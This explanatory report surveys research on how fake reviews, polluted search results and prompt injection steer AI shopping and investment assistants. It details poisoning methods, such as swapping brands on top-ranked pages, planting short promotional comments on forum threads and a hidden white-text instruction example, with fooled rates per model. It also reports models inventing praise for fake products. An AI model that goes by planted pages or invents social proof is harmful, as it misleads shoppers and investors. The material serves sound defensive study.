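# How fake reviews and biased summaries mislead language models on products and investments

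## How reviews, summaries and news reach a language model's answer

People increasingly ask language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, what to buy and where to put their money. A model on its own has only its training to go on, and that may be out of date, or thin on the particular vacuum cleaner or small-company stock in question. Developers have therefore connected their models to web search. A search-augmented assistant is a language model that retrieves web pages for a question and writes its answer from them. A shopping agent compares listings and chooses or buys a product for the user. In China alone, more than 700 million people had used generative AI services by mid-2026, according to *GEOHunter* (2026), a measurement study of a network that publishes promotional articles for paying clients. The software company Adobe saw traffic from AI sources to retail sites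 grow almost sevenfold in 2025, a figure from CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?*

The retrieved pages are the raw material of the answer, and a good deal of that material comes from people with something to sell.

### A product question

When somebody asks ChatGPT "which cordless vacuum should I buy for a small flat?", it typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to search providers, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. It may send narrower queries after the first results come back. It can also use the person's approximate location and saved preferences to rewrite the question, so if a vegan in San Francisco asks about nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco.

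The search engine then returns a ranked list of pages, and the assistant uses those at the top. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, a study of fake products in AI recommendations, Luo and Chen (2026) write this stage as E = S(q; W), where W is the open web, q is the query, S is the search engine, and E is the evidence, meaning the top K pages (ten in their tests). The model receives E and q in one prompt and writes a recommendation from it. Anyone who can add a page to W that ranks well for q can therefore change E, and perhaps the answer, without access to the model, the search index or the user's prompt.

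How hard it is to add such a page depends on who controls publication. Luo and Chen sorted the pages retrieved for 225 Chinese-language product queries into three groups. Editorial pages, such as licensed media and brands' own sites, require some institutional standing. Commercial pages, such as marketplace listings, admit only sellers and hold them to a fixed format. User-generated pages, such as those on forums, question sites and blog platforms, are open to any account holder without an editor's approval. User-generated pages made up 23.2% of all retrieved pages but 52.4% of those in first place, and 74% of the queries had at least one in the top three. These are minimum figures, because Luo and Chen treated unclassifiable sites as commercial. Counting those sites as user-generated would raise the share in first place to 66.7%. The shares may well differ in another language or search engine,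 but the reason for the pattern is general. Search engines rank a forum post partly on the forum's standing, even though anyone can write the post.

Some assistants add a summarising step between the pages and the answer. ChatGPT may show summaries that the model generates from product reviews on public websites, and OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* states that the company does not verify the reviews or the ratings. Short product labels work similarly, so "budget-friendly" might mean that reviewers often mention good value, not that the price is the lowest. ChatGPT also draws on product data from merchants and other providers, and on what the model generates before it considers any search results. A seller's description, a stranger's review and a blogger's ranking can all end up in the same paragraph, and shoppers don't see the original sources unless they open the citations.

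### An investment question

A question such as "Is this stock a good investment?" can be answered the same way, with news articles, analyst commentary and forum posts in place of reviews. Some investors see a summary before they ask anything. Robinhood, an American trading app, shows subscribers AI-written digests on the pages of popular stocks, explaining in plain language what may be moving the price. Robinhood's *Cortex Digests methodology* lists the inputs: news providers such as Benzinga and MT Newswires, research reports, market data, analyst ratings, technical indicators and the aggregated trading of Robinhood's own customers. The system collects these periodically, and breaking news triggers an unscheduled digest. Robinhood describes its sources as vetted and applies checks for factual consistency, but it does not guarantee accuracy, and in *Cortex Digests* it tells subscribers not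 to treat a digest as a recommendation.

A list of vetted providers is much harder to get into than an open forum, but false information may still get in indirectly. In *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023) used an undercover investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to study fraudulent articles about companies. They found that the articles increased trading by small investors and raised prices. Digests summarise prices and customer trading, among other things, so a false article could in principle influence a digest even if the digest's software never retrieved it.

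Paid promotion of stocks is an old practice. In *Payments for Bullish Articles on Stocks Must Be Disclosed to Investors* (2017), the SEC announced action against 27 people and firms over articles on investment websites that looked like independent research but were, it alleged, secretly paid advertising. More than 250 of the articles included a false statement that the company had not paid the writer. One writer used at least nine pseudonyms, including that of an invented fund manager with a long career. An SEC staff alert, *Social Media and Stock Tip Scams*, warns that fraudsters also spread negative rumours about a stock, wait for the price to drop, and buy.

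### Optimization, pollution and injection

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means writing and placing web content so that AI assistants retrieve, cite or recommend it. The term first referred to rewriting a single page to make it more visible in generated answers. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) recounts that, in that early work, features such as authoritative language, quotations and statistics affected whether a source appeared. GEO includes honest practices, such as encouraging satisfied customers to leave reviews, which CUHK Business School recommends, as well as covertly publishing a "top ten" list tilted towards a firm's own products. Luo and Chen use the term only for the deceptive, commercial kind, which China Central Television exposed in a consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026.

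Many of the techniques sold as generative engine optimization (GEO) may not work. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most GEO methods were ineffective or harmful, while conventional search engine optimization still worked. This is only slightly reassuring, because a page that ranks well through conventional methods still reaches the model.

A polluted page is a retrieved page that contains false promotional content but no instructions to the model. Planting one is a case of information injection, which means placing false evidence where a model will read it. Prompt injection means hiding instructions to the model in the text it reads. OpenAI describes prompt injection as a form of social engineering in which a third party slips malicious instructions into the conversation.

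Suppose a user asks an assistant for the best lemon cake in town. Information injection occurs if the assistant recommends a bakery's cake because the bakery's blog falsely claims that the cake won a county-fair prize. Prompt injection occurs if the blog instead contains a line in white-on-white text telling any AI system to end its reply with a poem about lemons, and the assistant does so. The user can notice a poem they didn't ask for, but the cake recommendation looks like any other. Software that scans pages for stray commands could catch the hidden line but not the false prize claim. Luo and Chen likewise say that polluted pages in general carry no visible cue and that the assistant's output remains an ordinary answer to the question.

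*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes attacks on the creation, storage, retrieval and ranking of evidence, so adding a false page is only one way to tamper with it. If reliable pages can't be retrieved or are ranked too low, the model will work from the pages that remain.

### False, slanted, disguised

Invented facts, such as those in fake reviews, are the simplest kind of misleading material. A fake review is one that does not report a real customer's own experience, whether a person or a machine wrote it. It may praise the seller's products or criticize a competitor's.

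Text can also mislead by omission, even when every sentence in it is true. For example, a summary can mention a vacuum's strong suction but not its dead batteries, or a stock report can list a company's good quarters but not its debt. Checking the individual claims won't reveal these omissions.

Another kind of misleading material is opinion presented as analysis, as in the articles that the SEC pursued. A forecast that a share will rise is neither true nor false on the day it is published. Such an article misleads by falsely appearing independent, and a reader can only detect this by knowing who published it and through which account or outlet.

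None of this depends on whether a machine wrote the text. A customer with poor English may use a chatbot to polish an honest complaint, ChatGPT's review summaries may be quite accurate, and people wrote fake reviews for years before chatbots existed. A detector of AI writing, however good, would therefore not show whether a review is honest. But language models do make human-like fakes far cheaper to produce in bulk, including fakes that readers struggle to tell from real reviews, as Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) point out in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*.

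### How common fake reviews are, and what they do to people

The most commonly cited estimate of how many reviews are fake comes from Alma Economics' *Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023), a study for the UK government. It estimates that 11% to 15% of reviews are fake in three common product categories: consumer electronics, home and kitchen, and sports and outdoors. The researchers trained a classifier on Amazon data that showed which products sellers had bought reviews for. Earlier investigators had identified those products by watching sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. The researchers then ran the classifier on 2.1 million reviews from nine e-commerce platforms popular in the UK. The best predictors concerned where the reviews came from, chiefly whether a product shared reviewers with other products. Adding features of the reviews' wording did not improve the predictions.

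The 11% to 15% is a classifier's prediction, and nobody knows for certain which of the 2.1 million reviews are fake. Trustpilot, a review site for businesses, reports flagging about 6% of its reviews as fake, but that covers only the ones it catches. An examination of 720 million Amazon reviews in 2020 rated 42% "fake or unreliable", a broader category. Fake reviews are also cheap to buy. Global News' *True or false?* found sellers on social media offering 100 reviews for $180.

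This material can mislead people too, so language models should be judged against them. The best evidence on people comes from Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*. In February 2020 they asked 10,000 UK adults to shop for headphones, a dash-cam or a cordless vacuum cleaner on a website resembling Amazon. Each person saw five products at the same price. The consumer group Which? had tested all five and rated one a "Best Buy" and one a "Don't Buy", but the shoppers did not see these ratings. Some shoppers, drawn at random, received the product they picked, which gave everyone a reason to choose carefully.

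Among people who saw only honest reviews, 10.5% chose the worst product. When Akesson and colleagues inflated its star rating to 4.8 out of 5, the share rose to 16.3%. When they also added fake written reviews, it reached 23.1%. The share choosing the best product fell from 28.3% to 23.1% in that last group, so shoppers were as likely to pick the worst product as the best. Adding a platform endorsement badge raised the worst product's share to about 25%, while a banner warning of fake reviews, with tips on spotting them, brought it back to about 19%. Using a companion survey of what people would pay for each product if they knew the facts, the researchers estimated that inflated stars and fake text together lost shoppers about 12 cents per dollar spent. Regular Amazon users did worse than occasional ones.

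The experiment has some limitations. The site sorted products by rating, so the inflated stars also moved the bad product up the page, and part of their effect may have come from its position. Participants could not leave without choosing a product. The fake reviews were lightly edited versions of reviews then on Amazon. They predate ChatGPT by more than two years, so we can infer little from them about how shoppers would react to better-written fakes.

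Alma Economics ran an experiment with 4,900 UK shoppers, three similar products and no inflated star ratings, and found smaller effects. Well-written fakes made people 3.1% more likely to buy the product, or 9.2% for products over £80, while clumsy ones made them 5.3% less likely. Clumsy fakes still helped the bad product in the experiment by Akesson and colleagues. This may be because the fakes came with a 4.8-star rating and people in that group were a little less likely to report reading the reviews.

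### What different studies can show

Researchers have tried to measure the same influence on language models in several ways, and figures from different kinds of study aren't interchangeable.

In a controlled experiment, Luo and Chen saved a fixed set of real search results and replaced the most prominent real brand on selected pages with an invented one. They kept the rank, web address, length, style and surrounding text the same. If a model then recommends the invented brand, the swap is the reason. The experiment cannot measure how often such a page reaches the top of a real search.

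*GEOHunter* audited assistants in public use. It traced a chain from a paying client, through a GEO vendor and its accounts, to content platforms and then to the assistants that answer buyers' questions. All nine assistants tested cited the network's articles. The citations show that the assistants were exposed to the articles, but not what they would have recommended without them.

Market data cover real behaviour on a larger scale than laboratory studies can, but they mostly show association. Lerman and colleagues analysed more than 13 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. In the week after OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model, reviews without a confirmed transaction became more negative relative to those with one. New models contributed more to this change than price cuts did. The researchers suspect that firms were using AI against their competitors, but they could not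 see which reviews a machine had written, and Trustpilot had already removed the fakes it caught. Comparing the two kinds of review rules out causes that affected both equally, such as a bad week for deliveries, but not causes that affected only the unconfirmed ones.

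## Experiments with fake products planted in search results

Luo and Chen named their brand-swapping experiment FORGE, short for Fake Online Recommendations in Generative Environments. They built it to measure how often a model recommends the fake product when a polluted page is among the search results.

### How FORGE works

The benchmark covers 225 kinds of products and services, such as running shoes and concealer, in 15 categories that include phones, skincare and restaurants. Luo and Chen wrote the questions in Chinese, each requesting five recommendations for one kind of product or service. In April 2026, they ran a live web search for each question, discarded broken pages and video sites, and saved the first ten remaining pages. Twelve models then answered each question using the same ten saved pages.

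Before giving the search results to the models, Luo and Chen replaced the main brand on each of the top three pages with the same invented brand and product. Software suggested which brand to replace, and a person confirmed or corrected the choice. This took some judgment, because a page comparing ten toners has no obvious main brand. A second reviewer, working independently on 300 pages, chose the same brand on 75% of them. The disagreements probably don't inflate the results, since models did not recommend more fakes in the categories where the reviewers disagreed more.

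A model-and-product pair counts as fooled when the invented name appears in the answer the user sees. It doesn't count if the name appears only in the reasoning that many models write out before answering. The fooled rate is the share of all such pairs that are fooled.

Because an answer can name a brand to warn people against it, Luo and Chen checked all 1,154 fooled answers for such warnings. In 99.0% of them, the fake product appeared in the numbered list of recommendations. A search for phrases such as "avoid" and "not recommended" flagged only ten answers. The researchers read eight of these closely and found them all favourable. One, for example, said that an oven "avoids" cooking failures.

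They also checked whether the invented names appeared by chance, since the names were short enough for that to happen. Models produced one of the names in 5 of 1,680 answers when they had no pages to read, and in none of 275 answers when they had the original, unaltered pages.

### Results with three polluted pages

All twelve models recommended fake products, doing so in 1,154 of 2,700 answers (42.7%). The fake ranked first in 57% of those answers, so about 24% of all answers put a nonexistent product at the top of the list.

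| Model | Fooled rate, brand swapped on three pages | Answers with the fake in first place | Fooled rate, three pages wholly invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% | 11% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 28.4% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 16% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9% | 17% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 22% | 93% |
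| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6% | 32% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 30% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 25% | 85% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.3% | 45% | 100% |
| Ministral-3R | 73.8% | 53% | 99% |

The first two columns of figures cover all 225 products, and the last covers a subset of 75.

The six commercial models did better on average (33%) than the six open-weight models (52%), which anyone can download and run, so Luo and Chen's conclusion that bigger and commercial models are no safer is a little too strong. But the two groups overlap a good deal, and Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than all three Qwen models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recommended fakes three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

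The kind of product made at least as much difference as the model. Dining had the highest average fooled rate, 81.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a fake restaurant in answer to all 15 questions. Personal services (60.6%), dietary supplements (60.0%) and skincare (56.7%) came next. Phones and computers had the lowest rate, 22.8%, followed by home appliances at 30.0%. The supplements figure is probably the most worrying, because taking an unknown pill can do more harm than a wasted trip to a restaurant.

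The wording of the questions mattered much less. When Luo and Chen rephrased the prompts for two of the models, or let the models vary their answers randomly, the fooled rate changed by at most eight percentage points.

### The weight of the first result

Three polluted pages out of ten is a lot, so Luo and Chen also tried polluting just one. They ran this test on the six open-weight models, using 45 digital products.

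A single polluted page ranked first in the search results fooled the two weakest models, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral-3R, on 12 of 45 products each (27%). With so few products, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 41%. The other four models were fooled on 11%, 9%, 2% and 2% of products, and the average for all six was 13%. When the same page ranked anywhere from second to tenth, the average dropped to between 1% and 4%.

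This makes the earlier finding about user-generated pages look worse. Those pages are most common in exactly the position that matters most.

| Search rank | Share of pages that are user-generated | Average fooled rate with one polluted page at that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4% | 13% |
| 2 | 25.3% | 2% |
| 3 | 23.6% | 4% |
| 4 to 10 | 18.7% | 1% to 4% |

The two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same products, since the page shares come from all 225. In the main test, models recommended the fewest fakes among digital products, so a single page might well have more effect in dining or skincare. Luo and Chen didn't test that, and they ran no single-page tests on the commercial models.

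The fooled rate rose fairly steadily with the number of polluted pages. Across the six models, it ranged from 16% to 64% with three polluted pages and from 44% to 100% with all ten. The 44% was for Qwen3.6-27B, which left the fake product out of most of its answers even though every page it read promoted the product.

### Other kinds of fake, and other languages

Swapping a brand name is a crude way to fake a review, because the rest of the page still describes another product. Luo and Chen therefore compared it with two other methods on 75 products per model, again using the top three pages. One method added a promotional paragraph to an otherwise honest page. The other used a page about the fake product that a language model had written from scratch.

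The wholly invented pages worked best, with an average fooled rate of 78%, compared with 38% for the swap and 25% for the added paragraph. A vendor who writes whole articles for a client could therefore fool models considerably more often than the main results suggest.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception, as its rate fell from 47% with the swap to 24% with invented pages. Luo and Chen suspect that it filters out text that reads as synthetic. Contrary to the average, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 recommended more fakes after reading added paragraphs than after reading swapped pages.

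The added paragraph was usually the weakest method. One possible reason is that the honest page around it still names real brands, which could lead the model back to products it knows. Another is that the page mentions the fake product less often than a page with every brand name swapped. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

Luo and Chen repeated the main test in English with ten new products in each of three categories. The categories ranked in the same order as in Chinese. The English results were 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for San Francisco restaurants, compared with 23%, 57% and 82% for the matching Chinese categories. Eight of the twelve models stayed within ten points of their Chinese average.

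The ranking of the models held up less well. Gemini 3 Flash, the most resistant model in Chinese, went from 7% to 70% on both smartphones and skincare. A jump that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with a sample of only ten products. A model that does well in one language may therefore not do well in another.

### Do models resist because they know the real brands?

Luo and Chen's main explanation is that a model resists a fake product when it already strongly favors certain brands. To test this, they asked the six open-weight models for recommendations without showing them any pages, and measured how much the models agreed. For each pair of models, they divided the number of brands both named by the number at least one named. They averaged the results over all 15 pairs, and then over the products in each category, to get an agreement score for the category.

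Categories with more agreement between models had lower fooled rates, with a correlation of −0.65. That is fairly strong for 15 data points and would account for about 42% of the variation between categories. But agreement is only a rough stand-in for knowledge, and differences in the search results could also explain the pattern. In dining, ten pages typically feature about nine different main brands. In phones and computers they feature about seven, so some real brands come up repeatedly. A fake restaurant on three of the ten pages may therefore be the most repeated name, while a fake phone appears alongside real phones that several pages recommend.

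Luo and Chen's statistics give this some support. In the four models for which they had data, the number of different real brands in a category's search results predicted the fooled rate better than the model's prior knowledge did. They conclude that the variety of brands is probably the main driver. The two explanations are hard to separate, because models also know little about a market with hundreds of small restaurants.

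Experiments that change only the brand name give cleaner evidence. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, rank five product pages for each of 24 Italian shopping questions. They changed the brand name on one page but kept the rest of its text the same. The page ranked 3.21 on average under its true brand and 3.65 under an invented one, or 0.44 places lower. Under a less popular, unrelated real brand, it still ranked 0.19 places higher than under the invented one.

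Models favour familiar names only slightly. A page that drops by less than half a place out of five can easily stay in the answer.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found a much larger effect when nothing else distinguished the products. They offered three models one real skincare brand and nine invented ones with identical specifications, and the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. When they added fabricated clinical evidence to an invented brand's description, the models chose that brand 73% of the time. A familiar name seems to work as a tiebreaker that matters much less once a page gives the model a reason to prefer another product, as polluted pages are designed to do.

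### Does reasoning help?

Luo and Chen found that two small open-weight models were fooled by more fake products when they reasoned before answering. They tested each model on the same 225 products with reasoning on and off. Qwen3.5-9B was fooled by 56.9% of the products with reasoning on and 38.7% with it off. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the figures were 80.4% and 71.6%. Qwen3.5-9B was fooled by 53 products only with reasoning on and by 12 only with it off, so the direction of the effect in that model is unlikely to be due to chance.

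The size of the drop is less certain. In the main test, the same two models had fooled rates of 45.8% and 73.3%, noticeably below their rates with reasoning on in this test. Measured against those baselines, switching reasoning off would have lowered the fooled rate by about seven and two points, instead of 18 and nine.

A second analysis seems at first to contradict the first. Luo and Chen sorted the 1,350 main-test answers from the six open-weight models by what happened to the fake, and compared how much reasoning the models had written:

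| What happened to the fake | Answers | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model never mentioned it | 340 | 1,312 characters |
| The model mentioned it and rejected it | 307 | 7,983 characters |
| The model recommended it | 703 | 1,360 characters |

Models reasoned about six times as long when they considered the fake product and rejected it as when they recommended it. This seems to conflict with the claim that reasoning makes things worse.

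Luo and Chen argue that this happens because most reasoning is shallow. With reasoning switched on, a model uses the retrieved pages, including the polluted ones, when it might otherwise have defaulted to familiar brands. It tends to recommend a product after reasoning briefly about a plausible review, and to doubt the review only after reasoning at length. One of the four defences they tried, a prompt urging scepticism about unfamiliar brands, also raised the average fooled rate, which fits this explanation.

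The second analysis can't show that longer reasoning causes models to reject fake products, though that is a sensible interpretation. Explaining why a brand looks suspicious takes words, so rejections would be longer anyway. The table also pools six models, and one that was both wordy and resistant to fakes would produce some of the same pattern. No experiment in the study made a model reason for longer and then measured whether it rejected more fakes.

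### Invented popularity

When models recommended a fake product, they often added praise that was not in the polluted pages. Claude Opus 4.7, when asked about screen protectors, wrote that technical communities often recommended the fake brand and that it had survived repeated drop tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it as a first choice on review sites and user forums.

Social proof is the claim that many other people chose or liked something. Luo and Chen searched for 14 typical social-proof phrases and found that they appeared 1.5 to 11 times as often in answers where the model was fooled as in the others. The answers where it was fooled also contained fewer expressions of doubt.

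The invented praise probably doesn't explain why a model picks the fake product. Models may write such praise whenever they have to justify a product they know little about. The comparison doesn't rule this out, because it compares answers in which the model was fooled with answers in which it wasn't, not the fake with the real brands in the same list. The praise still makes matters worse for the shopper, because the assistant adds invented satisfied customers to the seller's fake product name.

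### Research agents that keep returning to the same threads

FORGE gives the model one set of search results. Deep-research agents run many searches for a single question and write a long report, which should dilute the effect of any one bad page. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* tests whether it does. The researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o-mini.

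User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of everything the systems retrieved. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had at least one such page that came up for several differently worded questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions.

The researchers then simulated a promotional comment about a fictional product or service on the most frequently retrieved of these pages. The comment was about 13 words long, roughly half the length of a typical search snippet. They added it by intercepting the search results on the way to the agent, so nothing false appeared on the live web.

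Unlike FORGE, this experiment measures how often the search returns the altered page. For Co-STORM, the search returned it 60.6% of the time, and the report mentioned the fake product in 50.6% of those cases, or about 31% of the time overall.

| System | Altered page returned | Fake mentioned, if page returned | Fake mentioned, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
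| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the best comparison with everyday use. Altering three pages instead of one raised the figures in that column to between 33% and 46%. When the systems read whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, adding a longer promotional text to three threads per topic still got the fake product into 18% to 31% of reports, although the text made up less than 4% of what the systems read.

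Some topics were much harder to influence than others. When the search returned the planted page, reports on investing in cryptocurrency mentioned the fake in 0% to 30% of cases, depending on the system. For alternatives to a roadside-assistance club, the range was 45% to 100%. The researchers guess that models treat an unknown coin with more caution than an unknown towing service. Fake brunch places were also mentioned more often than fakes in product comparisons, which is consistent with FORGE's results for restaurants and phones. Each of these figures is based on a small number of reports.

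After the researchers released a draft, moderators of a forum on medical supplements recognised that people were already trying this tactic on their forum. The researchers then ran 460 supplement questions through Co-STORM with a nonexistent compound planted in the search results. The search returned the altered page for 99 questions, and Co-STORM's reports mentioned the compound for 46, or 10% of the total.

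One of the researchers, Harold Triedman, suggested in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that planted text works because many agents treat a text's similarity to the question as a stand-in for its accuracy. That may be part of the reason, but OmniThink, which selects passages by their similarity in meaning to its topic, was the most resistant of the three systems because this selection step often dropped the planted text. Co-STORM did not filter the snippets it retrieved.

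The researchers only counted commercial agents' citations, because attacking the agents would have meant posting false material on real sites. User-generated pages supplied 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research. This suggests the Google product is more exposed, but an agent can read a page without citing it.

### One false page at the bottom of the list

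In FORGE, a polluted page ranked below first place had very little effect. But in *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) put a single false page after all the real results and still misled most of the models they tested.

The benchmark covers several kinds of harm, including pages that promote a particular product regardless of its quality and pages that make false claims. There are 60 test questions for each of these two. A model wrote the false pages, and another model judged whether the answers passed the promotion or the claim on to the user. People who checked the judge's verdicts agreed with more than 95% of them.

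When models received one batch of search results with the false page at the end, they passed on the promotion in 65.3% of trials and the false claim in 72.9%. With a deep-research set-up, the averages fell to 42.2% and 57.1%. GPT-4.1-mini's rate for false claims fell from 96.7% to 77.2%. Further searching helps, presumably because the agent finds other sources to compare, but the rates remain high.

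The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between these rates and FORGE's 1% to 4% for a page in a low position. For *SAFESEARCH*, Dong and colleagues kept only the test cases in which the false page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. This filter removed about two-thirds of the draft promotions and four-fifths of the draft false claims. They also dated the false information after the models' training, so the models could not check it against what they had learned. A false page about a recent event may be the only one that addresses the question, whereas a request for five good phones has many competing answers. The *SAFESEARCH* figures are best read as rates for cases chosen to be difficult.

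The two studies' findings on reasoning also conflict. Dong and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more resistant than other models, but they compared different models, and the reasoning models may have been better in other ways. Luo and Chen held the model fixed, which makes theirs the better test of reasoning itself. However, they tested only two small models, and their result may not hold for a large commercial model with far more capacity to reason.

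### From the laboratory to a real question

A shopper's chance of getting a fake recommendation is the fooled rate multiplied by the chance that polluted pages reach the top of the search results. FORGE does not measure the second chance, but it is clearly above zero, given the network that *GEOHunter* traced. Dong and colleagues collected 8,933 top-ten results for everyday queries, and a model classed 4.3% of them as likely content farms, which are sites that mass-produce low-value articles to attract search traffic. Most such pages don't promote an invented brand, and the figure doesn't show how many ranked first.

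The deep-research study comes closer, because its target pages had to turn up in real searches. But the researchers assumed, without testing, that the planted comment would survive moderation and that the search engine would pick it up.

Other features of FORGE, however, lower its measured rates. Luo and Chen did not try to find the most persuasive fake, and their main test used the brand swap, which was far weaker than a fully invented article. They therefore regard their rates as lower bounds. That is fair for how often a fake page changes the answer of a model that reads it, but not for how often publishing a fake page leads to a purchase.

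They also ran the models on saved pages with a plain prompt, rather than testing the apps people use. ChatGPT or Gemini may filter sources, run extra searches or use a merchant's product data before answering, and any of these could raise or lower the rate.

Finally, the tested models are no longer the newest. The latest in FORGE are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the deep-research systems ran on the much older GPT-4o-mini. Monaco and colleagues tested the slightly newer GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which still penalized invented brands only a little. That is some reason to expect the weakness to persist, but they tested how the models rank honest text under a false name, and their results don't give a fooled rate for either model.

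## Experiments on how AI shoppers respond to ratings, review counts and endorsements

In the experiments with invented brands in search results, models read whole web pages. A shopping agent often sees only a set of listings, each with a title, price, star rating, review count and sometimes a badge. Researchers have let models shop in artificial stores to measure how much each part of a listing affects their choices, and therefore how much a seller could gain by faking it.

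### How a choice experiment works

The simplest choice experiment offers a model several identical products and changes one feature of one of them. Suppose eight staplers are identical except that one has a slightly higher rating. If the model picks that one much more than an eighth of the time, the rating is the reason. Researchers repeat the choice many times because a model's answers vary, and they reshuffle the products each time because a product's position on the page also affects how often models pick it.

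Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shopping site that shows eight products in two rows of four. The model looks at a screenshot and puts one product in the cart. When one product was rated 0.1 star higher than seven otherwise identical ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. GPT-4.1 chose it 85% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 71% and the older GPT-4o only 28%. Models that missed the best offer in tests of price or rating sometimes described all the products as the same. Other times they mentioned the difference but dismissed it as trivial or as a display error.

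The main experiment used real Amazon listings, eight in each of eight categories ranging from toothpaste to washing machines. In each of 500 trials per category, Allouah and colleagues shuffled the listings' positions and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. A product with a high rating in one trial could have a low one in the next, so product quality can't explain the model's response to ratings.

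### What a tenth of a star is worth

To separate the effects of the features, Allouah and colleagues used a conditional logit, a standard economic model of how people choose between options. It gives every listing a score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the score is:

score = 5.388 × rating − 2.190 × ln(price) + 0.501 × ln(number of reviews) + terms for position, badges and the product itself

The natural logarithm, ln, makes equal percentage changes count equally, so a rise from $10 to $11 lowers the score as much as a rise from $100 to $110. The scores then determine how likely the model is to pick listing j:

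P(j) = exp(score of j) / [exp(score of 1) + exp(score of 2) + … + exp(score of 8)]

A listing with a higher score gets a larger share, and the eight shares add up to one. Anything that raises all eight scores equally leaves the shares unchanged.

If a product's rating rises by 0.1 star, its score rises by 0.1 × 5.388 = 0.5388, which multiplies the odds of a sale by exp(0.5388), or about 1.7. For a product that Gemini 2.5 Flash used to pick 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), this raises the share to 16%. The seller could instead raise the price until the score returns to its original level, which happens when 2.190 × ln(new price ÷ old price) = 0.5388. By this estimate, the seller could charge about 28% more without losing any sales.

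The same calculation for the other features and models gives the price change that would offset each one:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 star more | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

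Buying fake reviews could be very profitable when the shopper is an AI. If a product has 100 reviews averaging 4.2 stars on a site that displays the plain average, adding 100 five-star fakes would raise the average to 4.6 and double the count. Global News found 100 fake reviews on sale for $180. Under the estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, this change multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by about 12, which would raise its share of choices from, say, 5% to 39%. The real gain could be larger or smaller, because the formula assumes that every tenth of a star has the same effect.

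With Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" badge helped a product more than an extra tenth of a star did. It raised a product's share from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. When the models received the listings as text, without a screenshot, the badge raised the share to between 56% and 73%. But the platform normally awards such a badge, so a seller would have to deceive the platform first. The "Sponsored" label slightly reduced sales, so the models don't reward every label.

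Position also has a large effect, although a product's position carries no information about it when the order is random. All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand two. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and only weakened the effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

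The user's request can matter more than any of these factors. In a later round, Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position and added that the user was price sensitive. The models then weighed price three to six times as heavily and ratings much less. The value of a tenth of a star fell from between 32% and 64% of the price to between 2% and 5%. This could help protect shoppers on a budget from inflated ratings, at least when the product with the inflated rating isn't also the cheapest.

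The mock shop had no product pages or written reviews, and the models answered without the extended reasoning that many newer ones use. The results may not last long. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from slightly favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points.

### Putting a price on a sales claim

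Sellers can make claims such as "our best-selling model" even when a product's rating is low. Researchers usually test a claim by offering a language model two otherwise identical products, one with the claim and one without, and counting how often it picks the one with the claim. This test can't show which of two claims is stronger if the model picks the product every time with either one.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured a claim's influence on a model's choice between two products in terms of price. They raised the price of the product with the claim in steps, up to 26% above the other product's. The claim's price-equivalent is the smallest percentage price difference at which the model picks the product with the claim in at most half of the trials.

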